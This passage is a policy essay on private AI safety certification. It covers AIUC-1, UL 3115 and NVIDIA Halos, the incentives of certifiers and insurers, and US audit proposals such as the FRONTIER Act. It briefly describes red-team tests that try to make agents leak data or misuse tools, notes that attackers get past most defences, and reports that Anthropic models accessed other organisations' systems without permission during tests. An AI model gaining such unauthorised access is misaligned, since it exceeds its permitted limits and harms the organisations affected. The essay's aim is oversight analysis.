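S&P's ratings also rose when it changed who paid, without a new competitor entering the market. The Gujarat experiment is harder to interpret because plants there could choose among dozens of audit firms. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, they ended both competition for clients and payment by clients.

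This evidence suggests that dominance is less dangerous for fidelity than one might expect. If developers pay, ten certifiers competing to apply the same standard could well be less honest than one. But none of the studies covered the case that worried the theorists, a monopoly certifier whose clients could not leave and whose mark would survive a scandal. The studies also provide little evidence about stringency. Governments set the limits in Gujarat and New York, and buyers imposed the codes that factory auditors used. Of the checkers studied, only the rating agencies also controlled their own standard, and the evidence on competition among them is disputed.

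None of the studies varied who owned the standard. The closest thing to evidence on private ownership is testimony about Moody's, which became a separate listed company in 2000. Employees later told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that the company's culture then shifted towards revenue and market share. But the market for complex mortgage products was growing quickly in the same years, and that alone could have changed the company's priorities. Moody's had also been charging issuers for 30 years by then, so its dependence on clients predated the listing.

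Rare AI failures would be much harder to study than any of these harms. In Gujarat, somebody could measure the same pollution again, typically ten days after the audit. A bond default can take years to appear, and Becker and Milbourn note that this makes feedback on ratings slow and imprecise. Suppose one in 1,000 AI systems approved by a careful certifier causes serious harm each year, compared with two in 1,000 approved by a lax one. A researcher would have to follow about 23,500 systems from each certifier for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

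Repeating the certifier's tests would be much quicker than waiting to see whether anybody gets hurt. A second laboratory could test a sample of certified systems and compare its results with the certifier's. This would show whether the systems met the standard, but not whether the standard had the right requirements.

Governments could run such tests themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looked at nine industries and found that public bodies do more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain and companies' claims are expensive to verify, as in aviation. It recommends direct public involvement in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, but it did not measure whether public audits work better than private ones.

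A laboratory that repeats the tests will need the same version of the system that the first auditor examined, or the developer could blame an update for any difference in the results. The certifier would have to require developers to keep a copy of that version and give the laboratory access to it.

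## AI safety marks now in use

The AI safety marks on sale today are too new for studies like these. AIUC-1, probably the best known, dates from 2025, and UL Solutions issued its first certificates under UL 3115 in March 2026. But documents from the marks' owners and auditors show who does each job and who loses money when a certified system fails, which gives a fair idea of where each mark could go wrong.

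### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which take actions for their users instead of only answering questions. A customer-service agent that can send refunds, for example, may send one it shouldn't. AIUC works through this case in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. The developer shows that the agent can use only approved tools, has transaction limits, and keeps a record of every tool it uses. A tester then tries to make the agent do things it has no permission to do. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional.

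The standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps applicants. The requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC approved, says in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the developer's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps the developer add whatever is missing. It then tests the agent with prompts designed to make it leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. An auditor such as Schellman reviews all the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. If it does, AIUC issues a certificate that lasts a year and repeats the technical tests every quarter during that time.

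The number of tests varies by client. ElevenLabs faced more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights. The accounting firm KPMG told CFO Dive that its data-capture agent had gone through more than 900 tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. If those 900 tests were a random sample of what the agent will meet in use, it could still fail seriously as often as about once in 300 attempts (at 95% confidence). With 5,000 tests and no serious failures, that limit would be about once in 1,700.

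The tests are not a random sample of ordinary use. Most are harder, so the true failure rate with ordinary customers is probably lower. This reasoning does not extend to determined attackers, who can study a defence and adapt. Nathan Labenz raised this problem when he interviewed AIUC's founders for The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, citing research in which human attackers got past practically every defence. Rune Kvist, one of the founders, replied that there is no clear point at which to stop testing, and that the amount depends on how much assurance people want and will pay for. Spence's problem applies here too, because developers pay for the tests, and those least keen to pay may have the most influence on how many tests there are.

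#### Keeping the standard current

AIUC revises the standard on the first day of each calendar quarter, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers. A committee that has to hold votes and answer objections is unlikely to match that pace. The quarterly retests also matter, but a developer that updates its agent every week will release about a dozen versions between tests.

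Suggestions for revisions come from researchers, from companies that buy agents and from the developers that AIUC certifies. The buyers belong to a fast-growing consortium. In February 2026 Schellman put its membership at more than 60 security leaders, and KPMG, which joined after getting its own certificate, later put it at more than 250. Buyers help balance the developers' influence because they suffer when a certified agent fails. But AIUC decides whether to follow their advice, and a member such as KPMG has the interests of both a buyer and a certified company.

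#### One company in several roles

The criticism that AIUC holds conflicting roles comes mainly from two computer security professionals, Zack Korman and Lenny Zeltser. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser also objects that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the developer decides which of its systems to submit and which tools and data the audit will cover. He adds that the developer chooses its auditor, and auditors want repeat business.

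AIUC could easily make clear which AI agent a certificate covers. It has already proposed to the Financial Stability Board a definition of an AI agent and a list of what an assessment's boundary should include, such as the model version, the agent's permissions and the systems it connects to. If every certificate had to state these details, a buyer could quickly check whether it covered the agent on offer.

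The choice of auditor matters less than in an ordinary audit because AIUC runs the technical tests whichever auditor the developer picks. There are few auditors to choose from anyway. Schellman was the only one in February 2026, and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on 4 November. But AIUC also approves the auditors, so they have little reason to question its tests.

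AIUC helps developers prepare for tests that it then runs. This conflict is more serious than the one over insurance but gets less attention. According to Cabahu's listing, auditors may not also prepare clients, and Schellman advertises that it gives no advice. AIUC's founders, however, told Labenz that their smallest customer had two or three employees and needed hands-on help to put the required security measures in place. International rules for bodies that certify management systems forbid this kind of consulting, because a certifier that has designed a safeguard will not want to find fault with it.

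The help probably makes agents safer, because experts repair insecure products for tiny companies, and some developers would never manage that alone. But it also makes a pass less valuable as evidence. Similarly, TRUSTe's seal could have improved every website that applied and still have been a poor guide to which ones to trust.

Repeated tests raise a similar problem, because AI agents behave somewhat randomly and a flawed one can pass by luck. *Why You Should Join* explains that when an agent fails, AIUC works with the developer and retests the failed cases until they pass. That is sensible if the developer has fixed the cause. But suppose the developer hasn't, and the agent sends an improper refund in 1% of attempts. If a test consists of 50 attempts, the agent has a 61% chance of passing one test and a 94% chance of passing at least one of three. AIUC could guard against this by using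 new attacks in each round and requiring many more clean attempts after a failure than before one.

AIUC's investors are a smaller concern. Fortune lists Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among them, and Kvist was Anthropic's first product hire. Labenz, the interviewer, has also invested. Anthropic and its competitors sell agents, so AIUC may one day have to judge products from both. One person's stake in a startup is a far weaker conflict of interest than a certifier selling products itself, but if AIUC ever refuses to certify one of Anthropic's rivals, that company will certainly bring it up.

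#### Who would pay for a bad certificate

AIUC's founders answer these concerns by pointing to insurance. Kvist told Labenz that Moody's had nothing at stake except trust when it rated mortgage securities, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". He cited UL, whose early backers paid when buildings burned, as an example of what insurers can achieve.

But AIUC does not pay the claims. In the same interview, from November 2025, the other founder, Rajiv Dattani, said that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs policies and selects customers on behalf of insurers, who put up the money for claims. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), an account of a later interview, confirms that traditional insurers held the risk when ElevenLabs bought its policy.

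AIUC's own risk is therefore a loss of income. Dattani said that insurers would pay it according to their profit on the policies, so it would earn much less or nothing after large losses. *Why You Should Join* describes a weaker link between AIUC's income and those losses. In its account, AIUC earns a commission on the premiums that insurers collect, possibly with a bonus if claims stay low enough, and the commission is typically the larger of the two for firms of this kind. A commission on premiums rewards selling more policies, whether or not the agents are safe.

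AIUC would lose much more from a false pass if it paid claims itself than if insurers paid them, as some invented figures show. Suppose a false pass would bring AIUC $100,000 in certification fees and $20,000 in commission, and has a 2% chance of leading to a $50 million claim, the highest cover the newsletter mentions. These figures leave out the value of AIUC's reputation with buyers. If AIUC had to pay the claim, its expected loss would be $1 million, far more than the $120,000 it would gain. Now suppose that insurers pay, and that AIUC earns $3 million a year in commission across all its policies plus a $600,000 bonus in a good year. The claim would wipe out that year's bonus, for an expected loss of only $12,000. If the insurers also dropped AIUC for good, it would lose future income worth another $8.4 million (at the discount factor of 0.7 used earlier for a startup). Its expected loss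 would then be $180,000, which is more than it would gain from the false pass.

So the founders' argument works only if insurers would leave. Kvist says they would, and that AIUC would then go out of business. This is plausible, because an insurer learns about every claim, while an ordinary buyer may never hear that a certified agent failed elsewhere. But a single claim doesn't prove that the certifier was careless. If 40 properly certified agents each had a 1% chance of causing a large claim in a year, the chance of at least one such claim would be about one in three. Kvist also expects to lose money at first while AIUC gathers data, and insurers who accepted those losses from the start will be slow to blame the certifier.

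Victims are better off with an established insurer paying claims than they would be under the arrangement the founders' critics imagine, in which AIUC pays claims itself. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reported that AIUC had raised $40 million, which is less than the limit on one large policy. An established insurer can pay such a claim. It also has its own reasons to check AIUC's work, and might do so more expertly than any buyer. However, AIUC decides who passes and has much less at stake than the insurer, which pays when AIUC gets the decision wrong.

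AIUC sells insurance for both developers and their customers, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported at the launch, but a developer can get the certificate without buying insurance. Dattani expects nearly every valuable use of AI to need outside testing, but only the riskier ones to need insurance. If that is right, many certified agents will be uninsured.

### UL 3115

UL Solutions wrote UL 3115 for products that contain AI. It is an outline of investigation, UL's term for a document that covers kinds of product no existing standard fits. No committee votes on these outlines, and UL 3115 has not yet become a consensus standard.

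This makes UL 3115 quite different from the hair-dryer standard, although both have UL in the name. Here UL Solutions sets the requirements, tests the product, issues the certificate and charges the manufacturer. There is no separate auditor or insurer. If the requirements favoured tests that UL's laboratories were already equipped to run, manufacturers could not vote against this.

Unlike AIUC, UL Solutions has a lot of income from other products to protect, but many companies that want UL 3115 certificates will also be buying electrical tests from UL. An appliance maker might, for example, pay UL $100,000 for an AI certificate and $5 million a year for everything else. If UL failed its AI product, the company might take all of that business elsewhere, and UL would lose about 0.17% of its $3 billion in revenue and perhaps a similar share of its profit.

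Under the earlier condition for honesty, a certifier with a 2% chance of exposure could resist pressure from any client that provided less than 1.8% of its profit. UL is large enough to pass that test easily. But the condition assumed that a scandal would cost the certifier everything, and a faulty AI toy would not stop people from trusting UL's mark on extension cords. If a scandal cost UL only a twentieth of its profit, the limit would fall to 0.09%, and UL would have a reason to keep the appliance maker happy.

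### NVIDIA Halos

NVIDIA sells the chips and software that run many robots and self-driving vehicles, and Halos is its collection of safety technology for them. In October 2025 the company announced a "Halos Certified" programme supervised by its inspection laboratory, with Bosch and the self-driving companies Nuro and Wayve among its first members.

A chip seller judging its customers' products is an obvious conflict of interest, and the standard under which ANAB accredited the laboratory, ISO/IEC 17020, allows for conflicts of this sort. Its 2012 edition sorts inspection bodies into three types:

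- **Type A** bodies are independent of everyone involved. They cannot belong to a company that designs, makes, sells or uses the items they inspect.
- **Type B** bodies are a separate part of a larger organisation and inspect only for that organisation.
- **Type C** bodies may belong to a company that designs or supplies such items, and may inspect for outsiders too.

NVIDIA's laboratory fits Type C, since it works for outside partners and its parent supplies a central part of what it inspects. A Type C body must keep inspection separate from design and sales within the company, and the same person cannot both design an item and inspect it. These are real safeguards, but they control individuals more than the company, and the inspectors still work for a firm that wants partners to launch products containing its chips.

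Inspection is also narrower than certification. An inspector examines a particular item and reports the findings. Certifying a product line, with continuing checks on later units, falls under a different international standard, ISO/IEC 17065. NVIDIA has described its laboratory as a complement to outside bodies, including testing companies such as TÜV SÜD and the government agencies that approve vehicles for the road. A carmaker can take NVIDIA's findings to one of these bodies, which makes its own decision.

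This division of work makes good use of NVIDIA's knowledge. Nobody understands better how its platform can fail, and a partner may wire up a sound component badly. But the arrangement protects the public only if the outside certifier repeats the important checks. The certifier will be tempted to rely on NVIDIA's report instead, especially when repeating the tests would require NVIDIA's help.

NVIDIA's laboratory is much less likely to find fault with NVIDIA's platform than with a partner's product. If a robot's camera system misses people in dim light, the cause may lie in the partner's software or in NVIDIA's, and only the second finding would be bad for NVIDIA's sales. A Halos inspection covers how well a product works with NVIDIA's components, so it is no use to a developer that uses a rival's chips. That would hardly matter for a voluntary service, but it would matter a lot if buyers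 or regulators began to expect the inspection.

The three owners divide the work as follows:

| | AIUC-1 | UL 3115 | NVIDIA Halos |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI agents | Products containing AI | Robots and vehicles built on NVIDIA's platform |
| Who writes the text | AIUC, with advice from buyers, developers and researchers | UL Solutions | NVIDIA, using published safety standards |
| Who tests | AIUC | UL Solutions | NVIDIA's laboratory |
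| Who approves the auditors | AIUC | Nobody, as there are no separate auditors | ANAB accredits the laboratory |
| Who issues the result | AIUC, after an auditor's review | UL Solutions | NVIDIA for inspections, outside bodies for other certificates |
| Who earns money | AIUC and the auditor from developers, and AIUC from insurers | UL Solutions from manufacturers | NVIDIA, mostly by selling the platform |
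| Who bears losses | Partner insurers, if the agent has a policy, while AIUC may lose income | No insurer, though UL could face lawsuits and lose trust | No insurer, though NVIDIA could face lawsuits and lose sales |

### Two standards that companies do not own

AI developers can also use ISO/IEC 42001, written by an international committee, and SOC 2, owned by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. Both serve a different purpose from AIUC-1. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI, with policies, risk assessments and people in charge. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on how a company protects its systems and its customers' data. A developer could do well on both and still sell an agent that users can trick into giving refunds they aren't owed.

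The rules on who may check compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 are stronger. A developer that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate goes to an accredited certifier, which reviews the documents and then looks at how the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Only licensed accountants can issue SOC 2 reports. Schellman, which audits under both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, answers to ANAB for the first and AIUC for the second. Unlike ANAB, AIUC has a stake in how many certificates Schellman issues.

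SOC 2 auditors need outside approval, but Zeltser notes that auditors' promises of "fast and easy" reports have still threatened the standard's credibility. This fits the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors needed official approval and filed false readings anyway. AIUC requires every applicant to take technical tests, which may do more to keep certificates accurate than stricter approval of auditors would.

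SOC 2 is slower to change. In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on new criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The draft adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned data and automated decisions. These guide the accountant's judgement but are not separate requirements that a company has to meet. Anyone may comment until 15 January 2027, and the final version would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt it early. By then AIUC will have had four more chances to revise its own standard.

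The AICPA's open process lets a developer with an unusual design, like Radiant with its ceramic burner, see a proposed change before it takes effect and object in public. AIUC, unlike ISO, makes its standard free to read, but being able to read a rule after its adoption doesn't give developers a say in it.

The AICPA and AIUC have partnered to offer a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reported that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. AIUC may gain more from this partnership than from signing individual clients. Large buyers already expect a SOC 2 report from companies that sell them software, so the combined package could bring AIUC-1 to thousands of developers who would not have looked for it otherwise.

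The partnership also gives the AICPA mixed motives, because it now has a share in the success of AIUC-1, and strong AI criteria in SOC 2 would give developers less reason to buy that product as well. The draft criteria cover much of the same ground as AIUC-1, so the AICPA has not left AI entirely to AIUC. But the next few revisions will be worth watching to see whether SOC 2 ever requires the kind of adversarial testing that AIUC sells.

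### How far the marks reach

No AI safety mark is dominant yet. AIUC-1 seems to be ahead among marks for agents, and KPMG names the coding tools Cursor and Lovable, the legal AI company Harvey and the customer-service agent Fin among the certified. Companies still publicize being the first of their kind to earn it, which suggests that adoption is at an early stage, since companies don't issue press releases about marks as common as the UL label on a toaster. KPMG called itself the first of the Big Four accounting firms to be certified. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes Fieldguide as the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory work, and *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes BlackLine as the first certified "agentic financial operations platform".

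That could change fairly quickly. According to *Why You Should Join*, once one chatbot company wins a large contract with its AIUC-1 certificate, its competitors will have to get one too, and this has already begun in customer support. The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies display the mark in its public registry, where many buyers look. But insurers do not depend on AIUC. Google has arranged AI cover for its cloud customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, and underwriters at Lloyd's have launched their own policies. As long as developers can get insurance without AIUC-1, insurers are unlikely to force them to get certified.

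None of the three certifies frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, on which other companies build their agents and products. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that testing such a model alone cannot show whether a bank has proper control over the agent it built on top. This is true, but testing a customer-service agent also reveals little about whether the model inside it could help someone make a biological weapon, or what the model might do inside the company that trained it. Kvist argues that the line between models and agents is blurring, citing Anthropic's coding agent. AIUC could therefore end up certifying frontier companies' products without examining the models themselves.

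AIUC-1 covers catastrophic misuse only lightly, under the heading of society. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a developer can meet those controls by putting guardrails in place or by documenting them. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society. The standard's checks are therefore most thorough for failures that worry corporate buyers, such as leaked data and incorrect refunds, and least thorough for those that would mainly hurt everyone else. A private owner whose customers are businesses could be expected to set these priorities, but a startup certifying chatbots may instead lack the means to test for much more serious failures.

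There is also very little public evidence on whether any of the marks works. None of the owners seems to publish how many applicants fail, how many certificates it has withdrawn, or how often certified systems cause harm. Results come out when the client has something good to report, as with KPMG's 900 tests. AIUC keeps a database of AI incidents to design its tests. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, it asked for a common way to classify incidents and for case studies of systems that a bank had restricted or rejected. It could set an example by publishing case studies of its own.

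For AIUC-1, the shares of agents that fail their first technical test and that fail a quarterly retest after certification would be more informative than the overall pass rate. AIUC helps applicants fix their problems before the final audit, so nearly everyone who completes the process should pass. The retest failures would also show buyers how quickly a certificate becomes out of date. Insurers will eventually have better evidence in the claims records of the certified agents they cover. They could compare these with claims from uncertified agents they insured, after adjusting for how risky each agent's work was. That would be the first real measurement of whether an AI safety mark prevents harm. AIUC's partners have strong reasons to make this comparison, but they are not obliged to share the results.

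## Rules proposed for private AI certifiers

Developers buy AIUC-1 and UL 3115 certificates because some customers like to see them, but they can still do business without one. Several American laws and proposals would change this by requiring developers to hire an outside auditor or by giving certified developers an advantage in court. These rules could make the checks more honest, but they could also give the owner of one private standard customers who cannot go elsewhere.

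### Agreements and laws already in place

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company promised internal controls on its most capable models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

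According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company will hire its auditor a month before it needs the standards that the auditor will check, so it may well ask the auditor to help write them. The White House published the dates only on 3 December, which leaves little time to compare auditors and favours firms the companies already use.

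Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord also does not define who may do the audits, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which audits under AIUC-1 and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the criticism is correct.

The accord does not make any particular mark valuable. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows the measures to become law later. Six competitors could then write the rules for everyone else, the kind of opportunity that steel conduit makers abused.

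Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement reduces Spence's problem, because an auditor with a tougher test can lose clients only to other auditors, but that risk remains wherever developers choose their own auditors. The auditors that the six companies hire for the accord will also have a year's head start.

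Connecticut enacted a law in spring 2026 that sets up a pilot for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to verify AI developers or their systems. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five of them. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an IVO's certificate would help a company in court but would not shield it completely.

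The legal benefit of a certificate could be worth a lot to a developer. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of paying $500 million in a lawsuit, an expected cost of $5 million a year. A certificate that cut the payment by a fifth would be worth $1 million a year, even if no customer had heard of it. The limit of five IVOs should also make each approval more profitable, and by Strausz's reasoning an IVO with more profit to protect has more reason to be honest. But the department could approve fewer than five, and if it approved only one, developers would have to meet that IVO's criteria to get the legal benefit.

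### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed it. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their framework and safeguards were good enough.

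Under the bill, mitigation is good enough if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is too vague to test against, so each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Commerce Department would approve when granting the licence. An IVO would both own and apply its standard, much as AIUC does. Licensed IVOs could have quite different standards, and developers would choose between them.

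The drafters addressed some of the incentives. An auditor and a developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee must not depend on the result. An IVO must report at least every six months and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress a bad one. The department must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had warned about the problem and the developer ignored it. The department must also revoke the licence if the IVO's methods become obsolete, which gives the IVO a strong reason to keep its standard current.

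The department could also check an assessment by ordering a new one. In the earlier example of rare harms, the certifier had a 2% chance of exposure, which set its threshold for honesty at $1.8 million. If the department repeated a fifth of all assessments and caught half of the false passes among them, the chance of exposure would rise to about 12% and the threshold to $10.6 million. But the bill permits such checks without requiring them, and an official with a small budget may order very few.

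The proposed liability rule also weakens an IVO's incentive to be honest. A licensed IVO could not be sued over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so the victims of a billion-dollar cyberattack that physically injured nobody could not sue it even for wilful misconduct. This protection may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, since one lawsuit could bankrupt an IVO, but it makes losing the licence almost the only penalty for carelessness.

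The other problem is that very few companies are large enough to need an IVO. As before, an IVO can resist a client only if that client's share of its profit is no more than the chance of exposure times the discount factor. Suppose there are six such developers, all equally profitable to serve, and the discount factor is 0.9:

| Number of IVOs | Clients for each | Chance of exposure needed for honesty |
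|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 19% |
| 2 | 3 | 37% |
| 3 | 2 | 56% |
| 6 | 1 | No chance is high enough |

An IVO with one client has nothing to lose by giving in, because it would lose all its business if it gave that client a failing report. Competition between IVOs makes this problem worse. A simple fix would be to stop developers from changing IVOs for several years after a bad report. The bill sets no minimum term, but the department could perhaps add this restriction through its conflict-of-interest rules.

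A bad report would also have limited consequences. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing to retain an IVO, but not for receiving a poor assessment. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the developer would have to explain its plans and publish a redacted report within 30 days. In Gujarat, plants cleaned up mainly where an honest report was likely to bring a serious penalty. But developers would also have less to gain from a false pass, so they might pressure the IVO less.

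The timetable could help one private standard become dominant. The duty to retain an IVO starts a year after the department licenses the first one that can take on a client. If other applicants took longer to qualify, the first IVO could sign up most of the largest developers before it had a competitor. By the time others qualified, it would know its clients' systems, and officials would be used to reading its benchmarks.

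The bill would also override state laws that impose their own catastrophic-risk audit requirements on developers. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 as one of these laws. Connecticut's pilot might survive if certification there stays voluntary.

Congress is unlikely to pass the bill this year. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic supporter, was pushing in August for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. Unless it passes, the bill will expire with the current Congress in early January, but its sponsors, who come from both parties, could reintroduce it.

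### Other proposals

California's SB 813 would have gone much further than Connecticut's law by protecting developers from liability for harm if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in this year's session, but AI Frontiers expects similar bills to return.

For the developer in the Connecticut example, a complete shield would be worth $5 million a year, but it would also remove a reason to do more than the standard required. Suppose a safeguard costing $1.5 million a year would halve the chance of the $500 million payment. Without a certificate, the safeguard would save the developer $2.5 million a year in expected payments, so the developer would install it. With Connecticut's kind of help, the safeguard would still save $2 million, which is more than it costs. With a complete shield, it would save nothing, and the developer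 would probably leave it out unless the standard required it. A complete shield therefore makes the strictness of the private standard much more important, and gives developers more reason to lobby for a weaker one.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body that the AI industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. American brokerage firms fund a similar body, FINRA, a private regulator that inspects them and writes rules for them, which a federal agency has to approve. Because there would be only one body for AI, a developer that disliked a verdict could not take its fee to a competitor. But the whole industry would have an interest in keeping the body lenient, and a few companies would supply most of its money. Federal oversight would protect the public only if officials could tell a weak test from a strong one.

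The four main American schemes for outside checks differ as follows:

| Scheme | Who writes the criteria | Who chooses and pays the checker | What a good result brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company, for its own controls | The company | No legal benefit |
| Connecticut's pilot | Typically the IVO, under state approval | Typically the developer | Some help in court |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer for its framework, and the IVO for its benchmarks, both under federal rules | The developer | No shield from lawsuits |
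| California's SB 813 (failed) | A private body accredited by the state | Typically the developer | A shield from liability |

A legal benefit helps one mark become dominant only if the law ties the benefit to that mark. If certificates from five IVOs bring the same benefit, developers have no legal reason to prefer one of them and will probably choose based on price and how easy it is to pass. Virginia has asked a state commission to study IVOs, and the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 11636* (2026) would bar a developer's affiliates from acting as its outside verifier.

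### The argument over private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, uses the term "regulatory markets" for a system in which governments decide the results they want, license private regulators, and make AI developers buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argues for a version of this called "private governance" and compares it with bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned Ball's version into model legislation. They reason that agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules go out of date. They argue that private verifiers can hire specialists and change their tests quickly, and that competition should push them to improve. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the FRONTIER Act partly for these reasons.

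Government agencies are clearly short of capacity. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the yearly budget of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, which shows that a private owner can move fast.

Competition between IVOs is the weaker part of the argument, because a developer may just want an IVO that will pass it. Fathom's answer is that IVOs would be "accountable for real-world outcomes", as its co-founder Andrew Freedman put it when Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act. That would fix the incentive if governments could observe the outcomes soon enough. Suppose an IVO oversees six developers, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe if the IVO is lax and a 0.5% chance if it is careful. Officials would wait about 17 years on average for the first catastrophe under the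 lax IVO and 33 under the careful one. Even then, they could infer little from one event about whether the IVO they had licensed was lax or careful.

Governments could instead judge verifiers by near misses, which happen much more often. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents like these within 72 hours. Officials could compare how often such incidents happened under each IVO, although an IVO that was good at finding them might look worse than one that missed them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to design AI tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to.

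The AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI objects that these schemes typically let developers choose and pay their own certifiers. The evidence from bonds, factories and Gujarat strongly supports this objection. Private verification could still be a good idea, since the same bodies could do the work under instructions from someone other than the developers.

### Changing who hires and pays

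The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearing house that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign the auditors neutrally. This closely resembles the reform that worked in Gujarat. An auditor could fail a developer without losing the next contract, because developers would not choose their auditors.

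The main drawback of rotating auditors is lost expertise. If an audit team needs three months to learn how a frontier company works, a team replaced every year would spend a quarter of its term learning. Three-year terms would cut this to a twelfth, but auditor and client would become more familiar with each other. Auditors who moved between competitors would also carry secrets with them, so developers would insist on tight security.

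Participation in the proposed fee scheme is optional, which is its biggest weakness. A developer that expects a bad result has little reason to join unless buyers or the law require it. Pooling payments also doesn't fix a weak standard, and it gives power to whoever runs the pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests having an outside organisation manage such a fund, as the Meridian Institute did at first for the industry's AI Safety Fund. The Federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to political influence, so its proposed federal clearing house would need protection from that too.

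### Splitting up the owner's jobs

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that the company that builds an AI system, the one that tests it and the one that sets the standard should be three separate entities. If the law strictly required this, AIUC would have to give up either its standard or its tests, and NVIDIA could not judge its partners' use of its own components. A standard's owner that sold no tests would have less reason to tailor the requirements to particular tests.

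The FRONTIER Act meets Fathom's principle only if the government's one-sentence definition of acceptable risk counts as the standard. In practice, an IVO would decide who passed by applying its own benchmarks.

Separating ownership of the standard from testing would probably slow the standard's revision. AIUC sees new kinds of failure in its own tests and can add a requirement within three months, whereas an owner that did no testing would hear about them second-hand, though the law could require certifiers to report what they find. If the owner took a share of each certificate's price, some of the conflict of interest would remain, because it would still earn more when more developers passed. A flat yearly fee from each certifier would weaken that incentive. UL's history shows that legally separate bodies can keep a financial link, so a law would have to cover shareholdings as well as names.

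Brundage and colleagues want outside accreditation of AI auditors and an oversight board. Auditors of American companies already answer to a similar board, and one for AI auditors would fill the gap Desai found in the accord. Brundage now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits and has raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI companies' employees, according to The Decoder. AIUC is also a funder. Accreditation could reduce AIUC's control over auditors, so the proposal does not obviously serve AIUC, but the wider campaign for audits helps its business.

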